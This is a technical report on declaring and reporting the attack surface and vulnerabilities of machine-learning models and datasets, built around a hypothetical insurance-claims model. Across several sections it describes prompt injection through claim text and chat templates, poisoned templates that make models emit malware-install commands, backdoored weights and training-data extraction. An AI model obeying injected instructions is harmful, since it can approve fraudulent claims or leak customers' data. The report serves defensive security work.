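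A pickle file isn't necessarily malicious, even if it triggers an alert. Protect AI, a security firm that scans Hugging Face's models, reports in *4M Models Scanned* that by April 2025 it had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. These are the vendor's own alerts, and many may be false. In the *DITTO* survey, Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 pickle files and labelled 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found no malicious behaviour. Most were image-recognition models that legitimately call a function attackers also use.

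Confirmed attacks are much rarer. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub and found five malicious models, downloaded a total of 2,428 times. The "victims" in the title are downloads, which don't show that anyone's machine was infected. The scan covered 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). It looked for particular kinds of tampering, so it could have missed other malicious repositories.

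### What scanners miss

A supplier may want to declare that a scanner found nothing wrong, but the reliability of that result depends on the scanner. Of the 84 malicious models in the *PickleBall* tests, one scanner, ModelScan, missed 9 and another, ModelTracer, missed 40. Both look for items on a fixed list of dangerous actions, and no such list can be complete.

A scanner can also fail to reach a verdict. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three scanners on synthetic files, including 70 malicious and 65 harmless ones. ModelScan gave a definite verdict on only 67 of these 135 files. All 67 verdicts were correct, so a conventional accuracy score would be perfect, but ModelScan didn't finish analysing 48 of the malicious files. ModelAudit caught all 70 malicious files but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Running all three scanners and counting any alert gave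 the same detections and false alarms as ModelAudit alone. Because the files were synthetic, the exact rates won't carry over to a real hub, but an integrator who reads "no threats found" should still check whether the scan finished.

Qin and colleagues built a scanner that traces how a pickle file would use each function and has a language model judge whether that use fits normal loading. On their own benchmark, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. At that rate, it would raise about 67 false alarms on the 9,544 pickle files in their survey, whereas Hugging Face's scanner marked more than 3,000 files "caution" or "unsafe". The new scanner would save reviewers a lot of work, but the benchmark contains only kinds of attack that the team already knew about.

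A scan entry in a declaration should give the scanner's name and version, the date, the files it covered and the result. The result should have separate values for "did not finish" and "no finding".

### Code and templates that come with the weights

Safetensors protects only the weights file. A developer who invents a model architecture may put Python code for it in the repository, and the configuration file then points the loading library to that code. The library runs the code only if the user allows remote code, but many users do because the model won't load otherwise.

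The code runs before the library reads any weights, so the format of the weights makes no difference. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama fine-tune, published that November, whose files were a program for stealing credentials. Five hours later the same account published another model under a new name, with no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day. The security firm JFrog, which discovered the campaign, found no sign of real victims.

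Attackers can also ask the user to run a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model with a nearly identical model card and a loader script that installed malware. The repository was among the hub's top trending at the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that it showed 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a figure the researchers considered almost certainly inflated. Popularity is thus poor evidence that a repository is safe. If a model needs custom code, the supplier should list each script with its hash and purpose.

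A chat template is easier to overlook. It is a short program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads, and the software running the model applies it to every prompt. Whoever controls the template can add instructions to every conversation without changing the weights. The five models that Düzgün found all used their templates this way. In the larger of the two campaigns, the attacker uploaded two models with clean templates and malware hidden in the model files. The attacker later replaced the templates with ones that made the models begin their replies with a command that would install the malware if the user ran it. Loading the files did not install the malware, and antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert, according to ThreatRoundup.

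An integrator who checked one of these models on the day of its release would have found a harmless template. The declaration should therefore include a hash of the template, and the integrator should compare it again after every update. These models were in GGUF, a format that stores the template inside the model file, so any change to the template changes the file's hash. In a safetensors repository, the template normally sits outside the weights file, so changing it doesn't change the hash of the weights. Safetensors doesn't allow extra data at the end of the file, but analysts at Spectrum Security warn in a news report by 黃, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, that an attacker can still tamper with the template.

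The tokenizer needs its own hash for the same reason.

Datasets can contain code too. Some come with a loading script, a Python program that downloads or converts the records, which is as risky to run as a model's custom code. Hugging Face removed support for these scripts in version 4.0 of its datasets library in 2025, but older installations still run them. The supplier should state whether the dataset has a loading script and whether any records are stored in pickle format.

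### Attacks on what the model has learned

The supplier and integrator need shared terms for the learned part. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides them in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (AI 100-2). The 2025 edition classifies attacks by criteria that include the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and it has separate branches for predictive models, such as classifiers, and generative models. Describing attacks on the insurance model requires terms from both branches, because the model generates text and the integrator uses it to sort claims.

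An **adversarial example** is an input that an attacker has altered, often only slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. NIST calls this kind of attack "evasion". For example, a claimant might replace a few words in a suspicious claim with unusual synonyms until the model classifies it as routine, even though a person would still understand it the same way.

In a **prompt injection** attack, the claimant adds an instruction to mark the claim as approved, and the model obeys because it receives the integrator's instructions and the claimant's text in the same input. NIST separates direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker talks to the model, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in something the model will read. This attack is indirect if the integrator's software passes the claim form to the model, but would be direct if the claimant typed the same sentence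 into a chat window.

**Extraction of training data** means getting the model to repeat records from its training. An attacker might type the beginning of an insurance claim and let the model complete it with a real person's name and diagnosis. Membership inference, a related attack, reveals only whether a certain record was in the training data. That alone can be harmful if every record is about a claim for a particular illness.

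NIST's terms for attacker capabilities are at least as useful in a declaration as its names for attacks. "Query access" means the attacker can send inputs to the model and see the outputs. "Resource control" means the attacker can change documents, web pages or other material that the model reads while running. The supplier can state which capability an attack requires, and the integrator can then work out who has it.

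The insurance model is a fine-tune of an open-weight model, so an attacker can download the base model and develop attacks on it in private. Adversarial prompts developed on a base model tend to work on its fine-tunes too. The declaration should therefore state that the base model's weights are public, even if the fine-tune's are not.

NIST's taxonomy also includes poisoning and supply-chain attacks, so the fixed part of the declaration can use the same vocabulary. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. The paper lists 22 threats that a reviewer can look for in the model itself, including unsafe loading, altered tokenizers and leaks of personal data. This list is a good checklist for a supplier. Either vocabulary will do, provided the declaration names it and gives the edition.

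### The same weights face different attackers

A model's attack surface can grow while its weights and their hash stay the same. Suppose the integrator first uses the insurance model in-house, to summarise notes its own staff wrote. Only employees can put text into the input. Then the integrator connects the model to the public claim form, and anyone with a policy can try a prompt injection. If the model also reads the claims department's e-mail, anyone who has the address can try one, even without a policy.

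What the attacker can achieve also depends on the product. If the model only writes a summary for a claims handler, a successful injection produces a misleading summary, which the handler may notice. If the model can call tools that look up policies and send e-mail, an injected instruction could make it send one customer's records to another customer. A tool that releases payments would let the attacker steal money directly.

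The three models in the smaller campaign that Düzgün found had a template that instructed the model to download and run a script when a common phrase appeared in the user's message. ThreatRoundup points out that this works only if the user has given an AI agent permission to run commands. In a plain chat program, the same file could at worst produce strange text.

The risk of data extraction also depends on the product. A claimant who sees only "accepted" or "under review" learns very little about the training data from each query. An attacker has a far better chance of extracting data through a chat window that returns free text and allows unlimited questions.

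### Who can fill in which entry

So neither firm can describe the whole attack surface alone. Nathanson and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, found this when they filled in their own AIBOM template for Meta's Llama 3.3 models on an internal platform. Many of the questions required information that was unpublished or that they couldn't verify. They recommended separate questions for developers, who control the training data and the model's internals, and for deployers, who manage the software that runs the model. Their later framework covers only the model, not connected tools or data sources.

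A strict split doesn't quite work, though, because some entries need information from both sides.

| Who can fill it in | Entries |
|---|---|
| Supplier only | Files and formats as released; reasons for any custom code; changes to the base model's template and tokenizer; personal data in the fine-tuning set; who could add records to that set |
| Integrator only | Who can write to each input channel; tools and permissions; who sees the output and how often they can query; loader and its settings |
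| Both together | Exposure to adversarial examples, prompt injection and data extraction; the chat template actually in use |

The integrator should list the files and formats itself, but it also needs the supplier's list to tell whether an unexpected script was meant to be in the release.

For the shared entries, the supplier can write a condition and the integrator can check whether it holds. For example, the supplier writes that indirect prompt injection requires resource control over the text of the claim. The integrator knows from its records that the public can write this text, so the attack is possible in this product. The same entry would give a different answer for the in-house version. The chat template is a shared entry because the supplier provides one but the integrator's software may replace it.

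Suppliers can answer "unknown", but they usually shouldn't answer "not applicable". A supplier that has never tested the model against prompt injection can't rule out the attack just because it has used the model only with trusted text.

### The declaration for the insurance model and its dataset

Before the release, the supplier goes through its repository and finds a pickle file of training settings. The model runs without it, so the supplier deletes it. The attack-surface part of the declaration could then look like this:

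```json
{
  "vocabulary": "NIST AI 100-2, 2025 edition",
  "model": {
    "subject": "pkg:huggingface/example-supplier/claims-reader-8b@4f1c...",
    "files": [
      { "name": "model.safetensors", "runsCode": "never", "sha256": "9b0e..." },
      { "name": "tokenizer.json", "runsCode": "never", "sha256": "27d4..." },
      { "name": "chat_template.jinja", "runsCode": "on every prompt",
        "changedFromBase": true, "sha256": "c8f0..." }
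    ],
    "customCodeRequired": false,
    "baseWeightsPublic": true,
    "learned": [
      { "attack": "indirect prompt injection",
        "channel": "claim text",
        "requires": "resource control",
        "integratorToState": ["who writes the text", "tools and permissions"] },
      { "attack": "evasion",
        "channel": "claim text",
        "requires": "resource control",
        "integratorToState": ["decisions made without human review"] },
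      { "attack": "data extraction",
        "requires": "query access",
        "dataAtRisk": "names and diagnoses in claims-50k",
        "baseModelData": "unknown to supplier",
        "integratorToState": ["who sees the output", "query limits"] }
    ]
  },
  "dataset": {
    "subject": "claims-50k",
    "files": [
      { "name": "claims.jsonl", "runsCode": "never", "sha256": "e51d..." }
    ],
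    "loadingScript": false,
    "personalData": ["names", "diagnoses"],
    "textWrittenBy": "claimants",
    "screenedForInstructions": false
  }
}
```

The last two dataset entries matter if the integrator uses the claims for more than retraining. If it puts a few old claims into each prompt as examples, any instruction that a claimant hid in one of them would reach the model, even if the new claim is harmless.

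The integrator of the claims reader would answer that members of the public write the claim text, that the model has no tools, that a person reviews every rejection but not every approval, and that claimants see only the decision. Given these answers, the integrator would focus on wrongful approvals and worry less about data extraction, at least until someone adds a chat window.

The existing formats can hold most of this, but in scattered places:

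| Information | CycloneDX 1.6 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each file and its hash | Component of type "file" | File element |
| Kinds of input the model takes | "inputs" in the model card | "informationAboutApplication" |
| Ways to mislead the model | "technicalLimitations" | "limitation" |
| Personal data in the dataset | "sensitiveData" | "hasSensitivePersonalInformation" |
| Whether a file runs code | Custom property | Annotation or extension |
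| Link to the full description | External reference of type "threat-model" | External reference of type "securityThreatModel" |

In October 2025, Nathanson and colleagues compared their own fields with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6. They found that SPDX matched well on identity and evaluation results, but that most of their categories had no natural place in CycloneDX. The gap matters less if the supplier describes the attack surface in a separate file and links to it, which both formats allow. An ordinary SBOM tool will read the link but not the file, so the supplier should repeat the few facts that software can act on, such as "customCodeRequired", as custom properties in the main record. An integrator with 200 models could then use a single search to list every one that needs custom code.

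## Reporting known vulnerabilities

The attack-surface entries describe how someone could attack the insurance model, and the next part of the declaration lists the weaknesses that people have already found. Software suppliers have an established system for reporting these weaknesses, and it works for the software around a model. It works for weights only when the problem belongs to a particular file or version, and most reports about a model's behaviour do not describe a problem of that kind.

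### From a flaw to a status

When a researcher finds a flaw in a published product, it normally gets a CVE number, an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme. The researcher, the supplier and the customer can then be sure they mean the same flaw. More than 530 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can issue these numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Many are suppliers that number the flaws in their own products.

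The supplier then publishes an advisory that describes the flaw and recommends what to do. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a format for machine-readable advisories. Under CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), each VEX statement gives one status for one vulnerability in one or more products. The statement can be part of a CSAF advisory or a CycloneDX file, or stand alone.

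| Status | Meaning | What the author must add |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | The vulnerability does not affect the product, so customers need do nothing | One of five standard reasons, or a written explanation |
| Affected | The vulnerability affects the product | A statement of what customers should do |
| Fixed | The product contains a fix | Nothing |
| Under investigation | The author has not reached a conclusion | Nothing yet, but the status should change later |

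VEX has no default status, so an integrator can't infer anything from a missing statement.

The "not affected" status saves the most work. *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that attackers can't exploit about 95% of the vulnerabilities in the components an SBOM lists. Without VEX, a customer's SBOM search would flag all of them.

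### A flaw in the loading library

The claims reader uses PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, to run the model. In April 2025 the PyTorch project disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a malicious model file run code even when the user had switched on the restricted loader. The flaw affects versions up to 2.5.1, and version 2.6.0 fixes it.

Suppose the claims reader still contains version 2.5.1. The flaw is in a function called `torch.load`, which opens pickle files, and the claims reader loads its weights from a safetensors file without calling that function. The integrator can therefore send its own customers this statement, shortened here:

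```json
{
  "vulnerability": "CVE-2025-32434",
  "product": "claims-reader 3.2",
  "subcomponent": "pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1",
  "status": "not_affected",
  "justification": "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path",
  "impact_statement": "Loads safetensors only and never calls torch.load."
}
```

Every line can be checked: a programmer can search the product's code for calls to the function, and the supplier's file list confirms that the release contains no pickle files. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), which defines the five reasons, warns authors not to assume that execution will follow a single path through the code, because an attacker may be able to divert it. The integrator should therefore check that the product doesn't fall back to a pickle file when the safetensors file is missing.

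If the product did open pickle files, its status would be "affected" and the action would be to install version 2.6.0. After the update, the status would be "fixed", which a customer could confirm from the version number.

### The five reasons, applied to weights

The five standard reasons for "not affected" were written with code in mind. Some also make sense for a model.

**The component is not present.** A product without any Java code can't contain the Log4j flaw. The same reasoning applies to a model if the problem comes from one identifiable ingredient. For example, if someone planted a backdoor in one release of a base model, a supplier whose fine-tune descends from a different model can give this reason, as long as the documented lineage is complete. Suppliers need to be careful using it for distilled models, which may have learned the behaviour without inheriting any weights. The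 reason is meaningless for prompt injection, because independently trained models share that vulnerability.

**The vulnerable code is not present.** The product contains the component but not the faulty part, perhaps because the compiler removed it or because the product uses a version from before the flaw. A model checkpoint can also predate a flaw, since one saved before the developer added poisoned data can't have learned from that data. But a supplier can't show that the faulty part of a model has been removed, because nobody can identify the numbers in a weights file that make the insurance model obey a claimant. The supplier may believe that further training removed the tendency, but its evidence would be a test result.

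**The vulnerable code is never executed.** In CISA's example, a program used the OpenSSL library only to generate random numbers, so it was safe from the Heartbleed flaw in another part of the library. In most language models, nearly all the weights take part in producing every word, so no learned behaviour is confined to weights that go unused. Some models activate only part of their weights for each word, but the input determines which part, and the attacker writes some of the input. The reason can still apply to a separable part of a model. If a base model also accepts images and the claims reader never passes it any, an attack through a doctored photograph can't reach the image encoder.

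**The attacker cannot control the vulnerable code.** According to CISA, this reason applies if an attacker would have to exploit at least one other vulnerability first. For example, only employees write the text for the in-house version of the claims reader, so an outsider would have to break into the firm's systems before trying a prompt injection. The supplier can't give this reason because it doesn't know who writes the input. The reason also no longer applies if an employee pastes a claimant's letter into the summary tool.

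**Protections in the product already prevent exploitation.** CISA requires that the protections completely prevent exploitation by known attacks, and that neither an attacker nor a user can get round them or switch them off. A filter that catches most injected instructions doesn't meet this standard, but a limit on what the product can do sometimes does. Suppose a researcher reports that an injection can make the model e-mail other customers' records. If the claims reader has neither an e-mail tool nor access to those records, the integrator can honestly give this reason for that report. It couldn't give the same reason for an injection that changes the model's verdict on a claim.

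Vendors don't use these reasons uniformly, even for ordinary software. According to Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)*, when the company has patched a flaw in its hardened software images, it gives "protections already exist" as its reason. It avoids the status "fixed" because scanners may not handle that status consistently.

The documentation of DevGuard, a vulnerability management tool, advises authors to work down the list in order, because the earlier reasons are stronger claims and easier to verify. For learned behaviour the order should be nearly reversed, because the first three reasons seldom apply and the last two depend on the product, which the integrator can inspect. The documentation also warns that if someone later removes a protection, the statement becomes false without anyone being alerted. An integrator that relies on the absence of an e-mail tool should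 record this where programmers who might add one will see it.

### A reported prompt injection

Now suppose a researcher tells the supplier that a claimant can change the model's verdict by adding a sentence to the claim. There is no CVE number for this, but CISA allows the author of a VEX statement to make up an identifier. The supplier could write:

```json
{
  "vulnerability": "EXAMPLE-SUPPLIER-2026-003",
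  "description": "Instructions in claim text can change the verdict.",
  "product": "pkg:huggingface/example-supplier/claims-reader-8b@4f1c...",
  "status": "affected",
  "action_statement": "Have a person review approvals. Give the model no tools for payments or e-mail."
}
```

The statement is valid and true, but its description would fit nearly every language model. It doesn't help the integrator choose between the insurance model and a competitor's, or tell an urgent report from a routine one. Only the recommended action is useful in practice. It is quite useful for the claims reader, because the integrator currently has a person review every rejection but not every approval.

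The supplier could narrow the description to the exact sentence the researcher used, train the model to ignore that sentence, and change the status of version 2.2 to "fixed". By CISA's definition this may be correct, since the product contains a fix for the vulnerability as described. But the researcher might get the same result by rewording the sentence or translating it into Portuguese. "Fixed" would then mean only that some attempts failed, whereas for the PyTorch flaw it meant that a certain fault was gone from the code.

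"Under investigation" is no better as a permanent answer. CISA expects the status to change once the investigation ends, but a supplier could leave every report about behaviour under that status for years and never admit a weakness.

For this kind of behaviour, the supplier should keep the status at "affected", recommend an action and link to test results that give the attack success rate for each version. It should use "fixed" only for problems whose removal somebody can check. For example, if a chat template contains a hidden instruction, the supplier can replace it with a clean file that has a different hash.

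### What the CVE programme accepts

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, don't exclude models. A CNA must not decide whether to issue a CVE number based solely on the type of technology, and the rules give artificial intelligence as an example. They define a vulnerability as either a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of "conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. An injected approval fits the second definition well.

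In practice, CVE numbers go to software. *Risks in AI Models*, the documentation for Mend's security scanner, lists CVEs for libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch and for tools such as Jupyter Notebooks, but notes that these don't directly address vulnerabilities in the models themselves. AI products get CVE numbers too. CVE-2025-32711, known as EchoLeak, covers a prompt injection vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an e-mail that caused the assistant to leak data from the recipient's files and messages. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers.

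Records about learned behaviour are much rarer. CVE-2019-20634 comes close. Proofpoint's e-mail filter wrote its scores into message headers, so researchers could collect them, train a copy of the filter's model and use the copy to design messages that would score well. The weakness was in what the model had learned and how much it revealed, but the record lists the e-mail product as affected. In 2020 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University published a single vulnerability note, VU#425163, for all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, because an attacker can make them misclassify inputs. The note was accurate but too broad to help an integrator decide which classifier to buy.

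The programme's AI working group has drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers. It covers prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. The group told the board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). Board members asked for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. A CVE record must state the type or cause of the flaw, preferably from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of flaw types. MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, notes that as of version 4.20 common attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them.

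### Whether a model flaw should get a number

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. It sorts most proposed CVEs for models into three groups. The first group describes flaws in the software that wraps or serves a model, and NVIDIA would assign the CVE to that software. The second describes tampered weights or poisoned datasets, which NVIDIA would leave to supply-chain security measures. The third describes statistical properties of models, such as memorising data or being susceptible to adversarial inputs. NVIDIA says these properties don't meet the CVE definition and that application designers have to deal with them.

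NVIDIA compares the last group to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into input such as a web form. The flaw is in the application, not the database language. The comparison is only partly right. An application can send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equally reliable way to keep instructions and data apart.

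The CVE rules cover this difference, though they weren't written with models in mind. When several products are vulnerable because they use the same product, each gets its own CVE number if that shared product can be used securely. If it can't, one number covers them all. An integrator can use the insurance model fairly safely by having a person review every decision and giving the model no tools. On that reading, the number for a harmful prompt injection belongs to the product that gave the model too much power, as with EchoLeak.

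Numbering every model also raises practical problems. The rules say that products should get different numbers for the same kind of flaw if they don't share the vulnerable code, or if the CNA isn't sure whether they do. Prompt injection could therefore need a separate number for each independently trained model, and perhaps for each fine-tune. The programme is already overloaded. GitHub alone published more than 7,000 CVE numbers between January and August 2026, as Cybersecurity Dive reports, and developers of commercial and open-source software are struggling to keep up with the reports they receive.

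However, integrators' tools search for CVE numbers, so they may never show a flaw that lacks one. Many of the features that seem to disqualify models from receiving CVE numbers don't disqualify other products. The CVE Program tells CNAs to issue a number whether or not a fix exists, and to issue one when they can't reach a clear decision. It also counts vulnerabilities that arise without any mistake in the code, as when faster computers make an old encryption algorithm insecure.

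The argument for a number, against NVIDIA's position, is strongest for tampered weights. Under the rules, a CNA may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to include a backdoor. In ordinary software, for example, when an attacker planted a backdoor in two releases of XZ Utils, a compression tool, the affected versions got the number CVE-2024-3094, and administrators around the world could search for them within hours. A backdoored release of open-base-8b would likewise have a name, a hash, a bad version and a clean one, and an integrator with 200 models would want to search for it in the same way.

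The CVE system can and should handle problems that belong to an identifiable file or version. A general tendency, such as obeying instructions in documents, is better reported as a test result. Products in which that tendency leads to a breach can have their own CVE numbers.

Two further rules limit when CNAs assign CVE numbers. CNAs should not issue them for products that were never publicly available, which would exclude a fine-tune delivered to only one customer. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique normally doesn't count as a vulnerability, so a researcher who evades the integrator's injection filter shouldn't expect a number for that alone. The security declaration should still cover both cases.

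### Databases and disclosure schemes for AI flaws

Several groups have set up their own records of flaws that CVE leaves out. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an open collection of failures in AI systems that includes ethical and performance problems as well as security flaws. Commercial scanners have private numbering schemes, such as Mend's identifiers for vulnerabilities without a CVE. These records make a flaw easier to refer to, but an integrator has to know which database to search.

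*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a central database modelled on the US government's National Vulnerability Database, with 15 fields for each record. The fields include an "AI-CVE" identifier, details of the model, the type of weakness, the root cause, the severity, how to exploit the flaw, the mitigation and the current status. The list is reasonable, and the exploitation field is useful because it records what access the attacker needs.

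The paper's worked example shows how hard it is to fill in such a record. It describes a membership inference attack on machine-learning services from Google and Amazon. An attacker trains imitation models on similar data, learns how their outputs differ between data they were trained on and data they weren't, and uses that difference to infer whether a given example was in the real model's training data. The record rates the flaw 9.0 out of 10, partly because it exposes confidential information. But the training data it lists is MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, so there was nothing confidential to expose. The same attack on a model trained on 50,000 insurance claims would be serious. A severity score for a model flaw means little unless the reader knows the dataset and the product, and Fazelnia and colleagues list this dependence on context among the open problems.

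The example's status is "Resolved with defensive techniques". These techniques are to return only the most likely answers, round the probabilities and add noise during training. According to the record, the first makes the attack harder and the second makes it less accurate. The record doesn't include any measurement of how well the attack works afterwards, so a reader can't tell what "resolved" means.

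A database also needs a way to receive reports. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the supplier privately, the supplier gets time to prepare a fix, and both then publish. The AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* sets out the minimum changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning, including for flaws outside the usual definition of a vulnerability. It acknowledges that the paper proposing the process leaves out the drawbacks, mostly because the process was untested. The group tried parts of the process at its second Generative Red Team event, at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, where 495 people probed an open language model called OLMo. A panel from the model's developer paid participants who showed that the model's public documentation needed to change.

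Judging a model against its documentation solves part of the problem with prompt injection. Nearly every model sometimes follows injected instructions, but a model that follows them more often than its documentation states has a specific flaw that the supplier can correct. Under this standard, a supplier can avoid flaws by promising nothing, so the approach would work only if integrators insisted on specific claims.

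If the weights are public, the supplier can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and a published example of a working prompt injection can be used against every copy. Delaying publication of the example gives integrators time to restrict the model's tools, even if the supplier never produces better weights. The declaration should therefore give an address for reports and state whether the supplier accepts reports about the model's behaviour and how soon the supplier will reply.

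An identifier has to lead to the right product, whichever database it comes from. At a CVE Program forum in July 2026 on flaws discovered by AI tools, a Red Hat speaker said that inconsistent names and missing identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component to the products that contain it. She recommended putting package URLs in SBOMs and searching for those. Model names are at least as inconsistent, so a supplier should put the model's package URL, including the commit, in every vulnerability statement. If the same flaw has a CVE number, an AVID entry and a supplier's own number, the statement should list all of them.

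### Advisories for datasets

The withdrawal of LAION-5B, the best-known withdrawal of a dataset, shows what a dataset advisory has to cover. LAION-5B, published by the German non-profit LAION, was a list of 5.85 billion web links to images, with their captions. In December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to child sexual abuse material. They had found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. LAION took the dataset offline and in August 2024 released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations.

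LAION couldn't list the bad links, as an ordinary advisory would list faulty parts, because the list would have served as a directory of illegal images. People who held old copies could instead compare them with the new release and delete what LAION had removed.

The VEX statuses work fairly well for the dataset. LAION-5B was affected, and Re-LAION-5B contained a fix, at least for the links that the organisations had identified. But developers had already trained models on the old version, and these included early releases of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Deleting a link from a dataset doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on the linked picture. Each of those models would have needed its own statement, and its developer might have had to retrain it before claiming a fix.

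A dataset advisory should therefore identify the affected version by its hash, tell users how to find the bad records, name the replacement and list the models trained on the old data. Suppose the insurance supplier discovers that 40 of its 50,000 claims contain hidden instructions to approve the claim. The advisory might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "EXAMPLE-SUPPLIER-2026-004",
  "dataset": "claims-50k",
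  "affectedVersion": "2026-03-01",
  "affectedSha256": "e51d...",
  "problem": "40 records contain hidden instructions to approve",
  "badRecords": "list of record hashes, sent to customers on request",
  "datasetStatus": "affected",
  "replacementVersion": "2026-09-15",
  "modelsTrainedOnIt": [
    {
      "model": "claims-reader-8b 2.1",
      "status": "under_investigation",
      "action": "Review recent approvals until tests are complete."
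    }
  ]
}
```

The accurate status for the model is "under investigation". The forty records make up 0.08% of the data, and the supplier can't tell from that share alone whether the model learned anything from them. An integrator that uses old claims as examples in its prompts should switch to the replacement version at once.

The supplier also needs to know who has the dataset. LAION could announce its withdrawal publicly, but a small supplier with private customers needs a list of recipients. Its contracts should also require those customers to forward the advisory to anyone they gave the data to.

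### VEX from runtime evidence

Radanliev and colleagues want to base VEX statements on how a system behaves while it runs. Their framework is for AI agents, which combine models with tools and other software. It reads the SBOM and AIBOM, records the exact environment so that others can recreate it, and monitors which components become active. It uses the declared components, the observed activity and the security policies in force to calculate whether an attacker could exploit each vulnerability, then writes a signed CSAF advisory with a VEX status. A reviewer can replay the run and check that it produces the same advisory.

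The team used public vulnerability data to test the framework on synthetic agent systems with 50 to 5,000 components each, about 10,000 component entries in all. The framework had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.92, and it produced up to 42% fewer false alarms than only matching SBOM entries to CVE numbers. Adding the AIBOM changed the result for 31% of the AI-specific items.

A recall of 0.92 means the framework missed eight of every 100 exploitable vulnerabilities, and an integrator that trusted it would leave those eight unaddressed. The 31% figure shows that AIBOM data changes the results, but it does not measure how many of the changes were improvements. Radanliev and colleagues present the numbers as evidence of feasibility, not of accuracy in real deployments.

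For the PyTorch flaw, this method would give the integrator useful evidence that the claims reader never called `torch.load` during the recorded run. Somebody should still examine the code, because the recording wouldn't rule out an attacker causing such a call. The method would reveal much less about a prompt injection, because the same code and weights process both honest and malicious claims. Monitoring could show that the model has no permission to make payments, which would support the fifth reason for "not affected". But it couldn't show whether instructions injected into a claim had changed the model's verdict.

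### AIVEX and the consequences of an attack

AIVEX, an extension of VEX proposed by the independent researcher Devashri Datta, deals with how much a vulnerability matters. SecurityWeek's *Meet AIVEX, a New Triage Model Built to Reduce Supply Chain Threat* gives the example of a firm that has a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 in an office analytics dashboard and one that scores 5.2 in the sensors of a delivery robot. If the firm went by the scores, it would repair the dashboard first, although the robot could injure someone.

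Datta wants security teams to add four kinds of information to each vulnerability: whether the component has a safety-critical function, which stage of the AI lifecycle the flaw belongs to, what would happen if someone exploited it, and how the deployment changes the likelihood of that. AIVEX records this information and the model's provenance in machine-readable CycloneDX fields, and turns it into a decision such as "remediate now", "defer" or "monitor". Datta told SecurityWeek that one software firm was about to ship the approach, that another was working on it and that the CycloneDX working group was considering the extension. The article includes no confirmation from any of them.

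The four kinds of information would make the prompt-injection statement for the insurance model more useful. Every product that uses the model has the same "affected" status, but the consequences range from a clumsy summary to a fraudulent payment. However, the integrator would have to supply most of the information. AIVEX also doesn't clarify what "fixed" means. A team could use it to decide that an injection needs attention today and still have no agreed test for whether the new weights have fixed the problem.

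## Reporting how the model holds up under attack

An attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under stated test conditions, is more informative for a model than the status "affected". A given version of a PDF library either has a flaw or doesn't, but the insurance model may reject one claim that contains a hidden instruction and approve the next with the same instruction, because the rest of the text differs or because the software picks the model's words partly at random. The rate depends on the test as much as on the model, so the supplier has to describe both.

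### Twelve successes in a thousand

Suppose the supplier writes 20 different instructions to approve a claim and hides each one in the same 50 claims, which the model otherwise rejects. The model approves the claim in 12 of the 1,000 attempts.

| Statement | Calculation | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is 1.2% | 12 / 1,000, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 2.1% | Trials are independent and equally likely to succeed |
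| An attacker with 50 attempts has a 45% chance of at least one success | 1 − 0.988^50 | Every attempt has the same 1.2% chance, whatever happened before |
| If no attempt had succeeded, the rate could still be 0.3% | 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000), a 95% upper limit | The same as for the first row |

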